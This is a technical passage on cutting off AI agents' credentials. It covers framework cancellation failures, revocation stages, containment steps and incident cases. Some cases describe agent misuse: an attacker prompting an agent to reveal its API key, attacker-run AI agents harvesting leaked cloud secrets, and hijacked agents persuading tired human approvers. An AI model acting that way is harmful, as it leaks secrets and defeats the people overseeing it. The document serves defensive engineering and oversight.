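Cancelling a task doesn't necessarily stop the program that carries it out. Agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) to pass tasks to one another. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancellation in both protocols depends on the other side's cooperation, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

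Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, measured what happens after a stop command in six agent frameworks. His small test programs, which used no language model, each started a tool, cancelled it or let its deadline pass, and recorded whether the tool's action still took effect after the framework reported the stop. A blocking tool runs until it finishes, while an asynchronous tool pauses at points where the framework may be able to interrupt it.

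| Framework | Cancelled blocking tool | Cancelled asynchronous tool | Tool past its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action took effect | Stopped | Action took effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action took effect | No result | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action took effect | Stopped | Action took effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action took effect | Stopped | Stopped; the framework refuses to set deadlines for blocking tools |
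| CrewAI | Action took effect | No result | Action took effect while the caller was still waiting |
| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Action took effect | Action took effect |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no deadline setting, so Khan used the one in the programming language. He also found 13 public incident reports in which users encountered cancellation failures or repeated actions.

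A rejection can fail in a similar way. Five of the frameworks can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, a parallel action took effect before the human answered, so a rejection came too late to stop it. In Khan's tests on ten tasks he wrote, GPT-4o produced plans that could trigger this failure in 14 per cent of runs. On more natural tasks, the models he tested made their changes one at a time, so they didn't trigger the flaw.

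Khan's tests measured actions, not requests for tokens. But a tool that survives its cancellation can still request a token if it needs one to act, so the broker can't rely on the framework to have stopped the agent. Khan's remedy is a separate program that must admit every action and refuses those from cancelled runs, which is similar to a broker with a fresh check. It blocked all the failures he had measured, provided that no action could bypass it, and added about a millisecond to each write. A broker's check covers only the creation of tokens, so an agent can still use a live token it already holds.

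### Refresh tokens, sub-agents and queued jobs

An agent can sometimes get a new token without going through the broker's check, for example by using a refresh token, a long-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The broker can store refresh tokens like any other secret, but an agent may also have one in an old configuration file from before the organisation had a broker. That agent can get new tokens directly from the outside service after its task ends. The broker receives no request and logs nothing, so the alert can't go off, and the organisation can detect the new tokens only in the outside service's log.

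Revoking a refresh token requires a request to the outside service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, published by the IETF as RFC 7009 (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), defines such a request. According to Lodderstedt's final draft of the standard, a service that can revoke access tokens should also cancel those issued under the same grant. This is a recommendation, not a requirement, and not every service can revoke access tokens, so some may work until they expire. Revoking a refresh token is also too broad a remedy for one cancelled task, because Alice's other agents may depend on the same grant.

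If a cancelled agent had split its job among 20 sub-agents, each might request keys from the broker under its own task identifier, and all 20 would still appear active. The broker therefore has to record each sub-agent's parent task and refuse its requests once the parent ends. Subramanian and Sengupta give the example of a holiday planner, in which a user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 and the coordinator gives $1,500 of it to a flight-booking agent. If the user revokes the coordinator's permission, a booking service that checks only the flight agent's own token would still accept it, while a service that checks the whole chain of delegation can refuse it.

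A queued job may run long after the task that created it has ended. For example, an agent might queue a job at 9:55 and another program might pick it up at 10:40. That program has its own valid identity, so the broker can refuse its request for a key only if the job still carries the original task's identifier. Scheduled jobs and automatic callbacks from other services raise the same problem.

A retry can look like either old or new work. Suppose an agent asks for a token at 9:59:59, loses its connection and asks again at 10:00:40, after cancellation. If the broker creates a second token, the alert should go off. If it sends the first token again, it should log the same token hash so that the monitoring program doesn't count the token twice.

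Frameworks can also cause retries. Khan found that when a paused run resumes, both versions of LangGraph restart the step from the beginning, repeating any action the step took before the pause. A step that had already requested a token would therefore request another, perhaps for a task that had since ended.

Shared work is harder because refusing every token may be wrong. Suppose an agent is preparing a report that tasks A and B both need, and someone cancels A. The agent should be able to continue for B, but not with tokens issued for A. Zhu and Wang solve this by recording every set of permissions that would be sufficient for a piece of work, and which one it currently uses. If either A's or B's permissions are enough on their own, the agent may continue after a new decision switches the work to B. If the work needs both, it has to stop. The switch must cover the same remaining work and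 can't add permissions.

Each log entry must record the task for which the broker issued the token. If an entry lists only "task A or task B", the monitoring program cannot show that the token was issued after its task was cancelled. If entries still list task A after it has been cancelled and the agent has switched to task B, every new token raises a false alert.

### How cancellations reach the broker

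The broker needs a way to receive cancellations from the systems that record them, and each method can fail differently. A revocation request under RFC 7009 takes effect immediately at the server that receives it, but Lodderstedt warns that in practice some servers may have the information before others.

A company that dismisses an employee needs to cut off access for the whole account. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that tells an outside service to revoke all of a user's tokens and to require a new login before issuing more. The login requirement means the request restricts the issuing of new tokens as well as the use of existing ones. This version of the draft was valid until 29 August 2026.

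The Shared Signals Framework lets one system tell others about security events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events for it, such as the end of a user's session. Under these standards, the login system can push each event to the broker as it happens, or the broker can poll for new events at intervals. A broker that polls every 30 seconds works from information up to about 30 seconds old. Push is usually faster, but if a message gets lost and nobody notices, the broker's information could be out of date for hours.

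With heartbeats, the system in charge of a task sends the broker a short message at regular intervals to confirm that the task is still live. If the messages stop, the broker refuses to issue new tokens. A lost cancellation message then does little harm, because the heartbeats end anyway. With one heartbeat every 20 seconds for each of 400 agents, the broker would receive 20 a second. But a fault in the system that sends the heartbeats stops every agent from getting tokens.

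Heartbeats can also go the other way, from the worker to the system in charge, which can reply that the job has been cancelled. Khan tested this with Temporal, a system that keeps long-running programs going through crashes. A blocking job that sent no heartbeats completed its action after it was cancelled, while the same job with heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped.

### Revocations that arrive but have no effect

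A system can receive a cancellation, store it and still not act on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with tool gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before they pass its call to a tool. They divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed message in its queue |
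| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and confirmed it |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during a set period |

Many systems report success at one of the early stages. Liu and colleagues show why that isn't enough with two cases that look identical up to C3. In one, every gateway then blocks the agent, while in the other, the message never gets from the receiver to one gateway, which keeps accepting calls. Someone who can see only the first four stages can't tell the cases apart.

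Their main experiment ran on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. An identity server called Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it to four gateways. The researchers then made 225 calls that should all have failed. In some rounds they used a firewall rule to block only the path from the second receiver to its gateways.

When all the paths worked, every call failed. With one path blocked, the second receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways accepted all 112 calls sent to them. Each of those calls created a file or a database record. Once the researchers removed the block, all calls failed again. The results were the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a separate set of machines.

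The 112 calls are 49.78 per cent of the total only because the researchers assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the second receiver's gateways before the test began. The experiment shows what happens when that path fails, and repeating it 60 times shows that the result is reproducible, but it doesn't measure how often the path fails in practice.

A second test showed that a live agent can continue to change data after its user has logged out. The agent, driven by gpt-4.1-mini, worked on ten file and database tasks, and the researchers logged its user out after its first tool call. With all paths working, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and all of them failed. With the revocation stored but not passed on, it made 344 more calls. The gateways accepted all of them, and 145 changed files or data. The agent made more calls partly because its calls kept succeeding, so the two totals don't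 measure how much more likely an attack would be. Only 4 of the 60 runs passed the benchmark's own check for correct task completion.

Liu and colleagues also compared three rules for deciding when a revocation is complete, using eight cases in which only one revocation had finished. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly classified the other seven as complete. A rule that stopped at C4 was wrong in five cases, mainly because forbidden actions had already taken effect or nobody had yet checked for them. Their full rule classified all eight correctly, but they had written both the rule and the cases.

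Adding polling to push delivery doesn't automatically fix the failure. In tests, polling worked as a separate delivery route, but it couldn't recover a pushed message that the receiver had already acknowledged, because the sender no longer treated that message as pending.

The study measured the use of permissions after revocation, not the issuance of new tokens. A broker could fail in the same way if it ran several copies of its decision service and one of them never received the cancellation. That copy would keep approving requests while the broker's status page showed that the cancellation had succeeded. The organisation should treat a cancellation as complete only when every copy has confirmed it. It can test this by cancelling a dummy task and requesting a token from each copy.

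### Proving that a task's access has ended

Zhu and Wang (September 2026) try to define when an organisation can say that nothing more can happen because of a cancelled permission. They call this state root-scoped quiescence, where the root is the original permission, such as a user's approval of a task. Other work may continue if it has its own permission.

They show that the usual signs of success leave gaps:

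| What the organisation observes | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| An acknowledged cancellation | Sub-agents and prepared actions may continue |
| The end of the agent's process | Queued jobs and remote tasks may continue |
| The revocation of a token | Tokens derived from it, or work already accepted, may continue |

The procedure begins with a cut, a permanent record that the permission has ended. After the cut, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or widen any access under that permission. The post-cancellation alert checks this rule. The cut doesn't stop a program that already has access, so every system that can carry out an action must also install a fence, a local rule to reject anything that relies on the old permission.

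The procedure must also account for messages in transit. A queue might report that it is empty just after sending a job, and the receiving system might report the same just before the job arrives. Both reports would be true, but the job would still run. Zhu and Wang therefore give each transfer a unique identifier and require a record of whether the receiver accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.

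The result has three possible values: the permission's effects have ended, something is still active, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success.

A prototype gave the expected result in all 17 test cases. When a task was only cancelled, an action already scheduled still took effect in both trials. It also took effect in the one trial with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the system rejected the action in both trials. In another case, which is particularly relevant to brokers with old copies of task records, a process loaded the records before the cut and tried to act afterwards, but the system made it reload them under a lock and refused the action. The prototype ran on local files and did not contact outside services, so the tests show that the design works as specified, but not that GitHub or Slack could take part in it.

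Such services often can't install a fence for one task or confirm that they have done so, so the broker can prove that it stopped issuing tokens but has to rely on expiry to end the use of old ones. In the worked timeline, the organisation could declare the task's access over at 10:06:30 if it knows about every token and the service enforces the expiry and cache times. If a refresh token might exist outside the broker, the correct result remains "insufficient evidence" until someone revokes the grant.

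## Responding to alerts and outages

An alert helps only if a person or a program acts on it. Detection means finding out that an attack is under way, containment means ending the attacker's access, and recovery means restoring normal service safely. If the 400-agent organisation cuts off a hijacked agent, it has contained the attack, but the attack will begin again if the organisation restarts that agent with the same malicious email in its inbox.

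### Six steps of containment

The organisation can respond in six steps, each more disruptive than the one before:

| Step | Attacker it stops | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow one agent | None completely, but it delays a hijacked agent | Continue at the lower pace |
| Require human approval for its requests | A hijacked agent whose requests look wrong to a person | Use live tokens, or get past an inattentive approver |
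| Stop issuing tokens to it | A hijacked agent, or a thief with its identity certificate | Use live tokens |
| Revoke its live tokens | A thief who copied those tokens | Use any new key created with them |
| Freeze the broker | Many hijacked agents, or an intruder in the broker | Use live tokens and copied secrets |
| Replace the stored secrets | A thief with copies of them | Copy the new secrets, if still inside the broker |

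The first four steps affect one agent. With the token bucket from the worked example, the broker has to revoke at most six live tokens for a hijacked agent, five from a burst and one from five minutes of refill.

A freeze has to take effect outside the component the attacker controls. If the decision service refuses every request, hijacked agents get no more tokens. An attacker inside the decision service could ignore an order to refuse, so the issuing service must also stop accepting the decision service's signature. An attacker inside the issuing service could ignore both measures, so the KMS must withdraw that service's permission to decrypt.

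An insider with rights over the broker could reverse any of the first five steps. The organisation should therefore remove the insider's rights first and let a different administrator control the freeze.

If an intruder is still in the broker, staff should replace the stored secrets only after they have removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected component. But if a thief is already using a copied secret elsewhere, staff should revoke it at once, even if some agents can't work until the replacement is ready.

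### The five minutes after a freeze

A freeze leaves about 200 tokens live. If the broker issued them at an even pace, the number still working *t* minutes later is

200 − 40*t*.

After two minutes, 120 tokens still work, and the last expires at five minutes. An outside service that caches valid tokens for 60 seconds might accept the last token for another minute.

Revoking tokens can shorten this period where the outside services allow it. Suppose the broker can revoke one token a second. Starting with the newest leaves no live tokens after two minutes, because the older ones expire in the meantime, while starting with the oldest takes three minutes and 20 seconds. A separate program should have its own permission to revoke tokens, because a freeze that cuts the issuing service off from the store may also cut it off from the login it needs to revoke them.

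### The Azure Key Vault intrusion

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in, then used them to act inside the victims' cloud accounts.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes an agent that found an application's secret in public code and used it to log in to Microsoft's identity platform. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for secrets and keys. A batch of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but the agent succeeded with the correct version about 28 seconds later.

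The victim had less than five minutes to respond, because the five minutes include a search of GitHub that the victim couldn't see. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this is one observed case, not an average. It is also unclear which tool was used. Help Net Security links the case to Artex, the tool behind the October attacks on Amazon's decoy servers, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributes the case only to agentic software in general.

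Of the six steps, only replacing the secret would have stopped this thief, who had a copy of a long-lived credential and didn't need a broker. Deleting the secret from the code would not have been enough. In a test by researchers at the secret-detection company GitGuardian, reported in the same Help Net Security article, an agent searching a simulated repository recovered an Amazon key that had been removed in the change right after the one that added it.

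Other attackers have been similarly fast. VPN Central's *Storm-2949 abused Microsoft Entra ID accounts* reports that one group read dozens of Key Vault secrets within four minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* reports that attackers who compromised an internet provider queried customer records seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected.

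Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who explored a victim's cloud for about 15 and a half hours with one program's login and used another program's login to make over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of the targeted accounts were lost, though locks on some resources blocked part of the damage without anyone having to react. Microsoft saw only five tokens issued to the login used for the deletions, no more than an agent in the worked example can get in one burst. An alert on the number of tokens would probably have missed this attack, but the long exploration gave the victim a chance to detect it.

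### Three weeks with METR's key

METR (2026) describes the theft of a key that gave access to publicly available AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine behind a Google login. A bug in the AI-written application silently disabled the login check, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker prompted an agent to reveal its key and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 (roughly $1,200 an hour) in free credits that the model's developer had given METR.

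METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its evaluations regularly use large volumes of model output, and its staff were used to seeing spurious rate-limit errors. The internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had hit those limits. The free credits produced no bill, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

Once staff realised that the extra use wasn't part of an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine. They immediately revoked the researcher's access, stopped the machine, copied it for investigation and replaced every credential on it. METR later added spending alerts to its keys where it could. Faster containment would have prevented little of the loss, because almost all of it came before detection. In the Key Vault case, by contrast, even an instant alert would have left a human team only minutes to respond.

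A second incident at METR shows how recovery can go wrong. In May, after a tip that attackers were targeting it, METR switched off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data. One of those services had a bug that could expose unpublished evaluation data, and METR switched the service back on a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher reported it, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

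### Which steps can wait for a person

Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a hypothetical security team that meets its target of acknowledging an alert within five minutes, but the data may already be gone by then. The essay argues that systems should refuse unauthorised requests before investigators have identified a threat.

A broker can't identify every hijacked request as unauthorised, but it can respond automatically when a mistake would do little harm. If it stops one agent for 15 minutes by mistake, it refuses one or two requests. Five false alerts a day would mean about eight refused requests out of 57,600. The organisation can therefore let a program slow or stop an agent on weaker evidence than it would require before waking a member of staff.

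A 15-minute freeze blocks 600 requests and affects every agent. It should be automatic only when the evidence is strong, such as when the issuing service decrypts a canary outside any scheduled backup. When the evidence is an unusual pattern of requests, a person should decide whether to freeze the broker, because an attacker could create such a pattern to shut it down.

Replacing one leaked secret should also be automatic where the outside service allows it. At an assumed 10 minutes per secret, replacing a whole store of 20,000 would take more than 3,300 hours of work. If staff could establish from a decryption cap and a complete KMS log that an intruder had read at most 1,800 secrets, replacing those would take 300 hours. A person has to decide which secrets to replace first, since some, such as a key to the payroll database, matter more than others.

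### Refusing requests when part of the broker fails

A system fails closed if it refuses requests when one of its parts stops working, and fails open if it lets them through. Hartman specifies what his broker does in each case:

| What is unavailable | What the broker does |
|---|---|
| Decision service | Refuses all requests |
| Issuing service | Refuses all requests |
| Store of secrets | Refuses all requests |
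| Log | Refuses all requests |
| Human approval service | Approves low-risk requests automatically and refuses the rest |
| Identity service | Starts no new agent sessions, but accepts existing certificates |

The broker can't create tokens when the issuing service or the store is down. The rule to stop issuing tokens during an outage matters when the decision service or the log is down, because the broker could otherwise issue tokens without a check or a record.

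The argument for refusing requests during an outage is that an attacker may have caused it. If the broker issued tokens without a decision, an attacker could obtain any token by crashing the decision service. METR's application failed open, and an outsider got in without crashing anything. Failing open is also harder to notice than refusing requests, because users seldom complain when a system lets them in.

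The main objection to the rule is that it lets an attacker or an ordinary fault stop all 400 agents. Each extra component makes a stoppage more likely. Suppose the first four components in the table each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently. All four work at the same time only 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6 per cent of the time, so the agents go without new tokens for almost three hours in a 30-day month and lose about 6,900 requests. Refusing a token can also do damage by interrupting a task, for example when an agent has cancelled a customer's booking and can't get a token to make the new one.

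Duplicate components answer much of this objection. If the broker could write to either of two independent logs, each working 99.9 per cent of the time, both would be down for only about three seconds a month. Duplicates help less if an attacker can disable both or if they share a fault. Even so, refusing is the better default for most work, because the organisation can estimate the harm from an outage but not from unchecked access to 20,000 secrets. Where an interruption would be dangerous, the agent needs a safe way to stop that doesn't require a new token.

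An identity outage cuts agents off gradually. If the agents' one-hour certificates expire at evenly spread times, half the agents lose access to the broker within 30 minutes and the rest by the end of the hour.

### Emergency access and unofficial workarounds

Hartman provides two-person emergency access for when refusing a request would do too much harm. This access lasts 30 minutes by default and bypasses the decision service, but it is still logged.

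Emergency access therefore helps only when the decision service is the problem. It can't restore tokens if the issuing service or the store has failed, and the rule against issuing without a log still applies. Emergency access also conflicts with the requirement that the issuing service accept only approvals signed by the decision service, so the issuing service would need an exception. The safest exception would be for the issuing service to check the two people's signatures itself.

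The draft doesn't limit which agents or services emergency access covers. If it covered everything, the broker would issue about 1,200 tokens in 30 minutes at the normal rate with no policy check, and a hijacked agent could ask for any secret in the store. Any rate limits in the decision service would also be off. The two people should name the agents, services and permissions that emergency access will cover.

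Hartman lists "Organizational pressure creates undocumented bypass mechanisms" as a threat and rates it high. For example, an engineer whose agents have stopped might copy a long-lived key into a configuration file and leave it there after the outage. Hartman's remedies are explicit rules for every failure and the two-person procedure, and he classes the remaining risk as a matter of governance and compliance.

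His own feature list adds to the pressure because it requires the minimal version of the broker to fail closed but includes emergency access only in the second tier. A small team with the minimal version would have no official way to keep working during an outage, and a person working alone has nobody to give the second authorisation.

After each outage, staff should look for stored secrets in use outside the broker and replace any they find. METR's stolen key was on a researcher's personal machine, although METR doesn't say that pressure contributed to this. METR has since clarified its rules on putting credentials on outside machines.

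### Approval fatigue

People who receive many harmless requests for approval may start to approve them without reading them. If 5 per cent of the example's requests need human approval, each of the 40 owners receives 72 a day, or three an hour. One person on call for all the agents at night would receive 120 an hour, or one every 30 seconds.

The second containment step, requiring an owner to approve requests, is practical only when it is limited to suspect agents. An owner can check six requests an hour from one suspect agent, but would have to answer one a minute if the organisation required approval for every agent's requests.

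In Hartman's design, the broker sends each request to the agent's owner or responsible team, who know what the agent normally does, and refuses it if nobody answers within five minutes. To counter fatigue, the broker limits approval requests, pauses after several approvals in a row, and flags changes in the pattern of requests. It also sometimes sends a "challenge approval", a harmless request made to look suspicious, to check whether the approver is paying attention.

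Pausing the approver may cause legitimate requests to time out, and an attacker could trigger pauses to block other agents.

Challenge approvals can at least measure how attentive approvers are. An approver who accepts one suspicious request in five would have about an 89 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten challenges. But a hijacked agent's request may look ordinary, so an approver could pass every challenge and still approve a real attack. Hartman reports no trials of these remedies and concedes that technical controls can't fully solve the problem.

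Under the draft, the decision service must ignore the agent's explanation, but the human approver still sees it on the approval screen. An attacker who hijacks the agent could use the explanation to try to persuade a tired approver. Hartman overlooks this in concluding that persuasive text from a hijacked agent poses no remaining risk. The screen could show the task description from the scheduling system instead.

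Approvers must use a physical security key or similar login to approve high-risk requests. This makes them hard to impersonate, but they can still approve a request without reading it.

### Timed drills

An organisation can find out how long containment takes by staging harmless attacks and timing them:

| Drill | What staff do | When the clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | Decrypt a canary record using the issuing service's identity | The KMS refuses that identity's next decryption |
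| Burst | Have a test agent request 100 tokens in a minute | The broker refuses the agent and its earlier tokens no longer work |
| Cancelled task | Cancel a dummy task, wait a minute, then request a token for it from every copy of the decision service | Every copy has refused |

In each drill, staff should record when the event happened, when it reached the log, when the alert went off and when access ended, so they can see where the delay is. For the burst, they should keep calling the outside service with the test tokens until it rejects them, because a dashboard may show tokens as revoked while they still work.

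The worked example gives a standard for judging each drill. With decryption capped at 120 a minute, every minute of delay in the canary drill would let a real intruder read up to 120 more secrets. In the burst drill, the agent should get five tokens before the limit applies, and the other 399 agents should be unaffected. In the cancelled-task drill, the broker should issue no token.

The alert on issuance after cancellation fires only when the broker issues a token, so the third drill doesn't test it if the broker correctly refuses. Staff can test it on a separate copy of the broker that has the task check switched off and can access only a dummy service.

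One successful drill proves little, since even if 20 independent drills all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Staff should run some drills at night and without warning, because people respond faster when they expect an alert.

The organisation should also rehearse an outage by switching off the decision service on a test copy and timing how long two authorised people take to open emergency access. If they need 40 minutes, a real outage would leave about 1,600 requests unserved before emergency access began.
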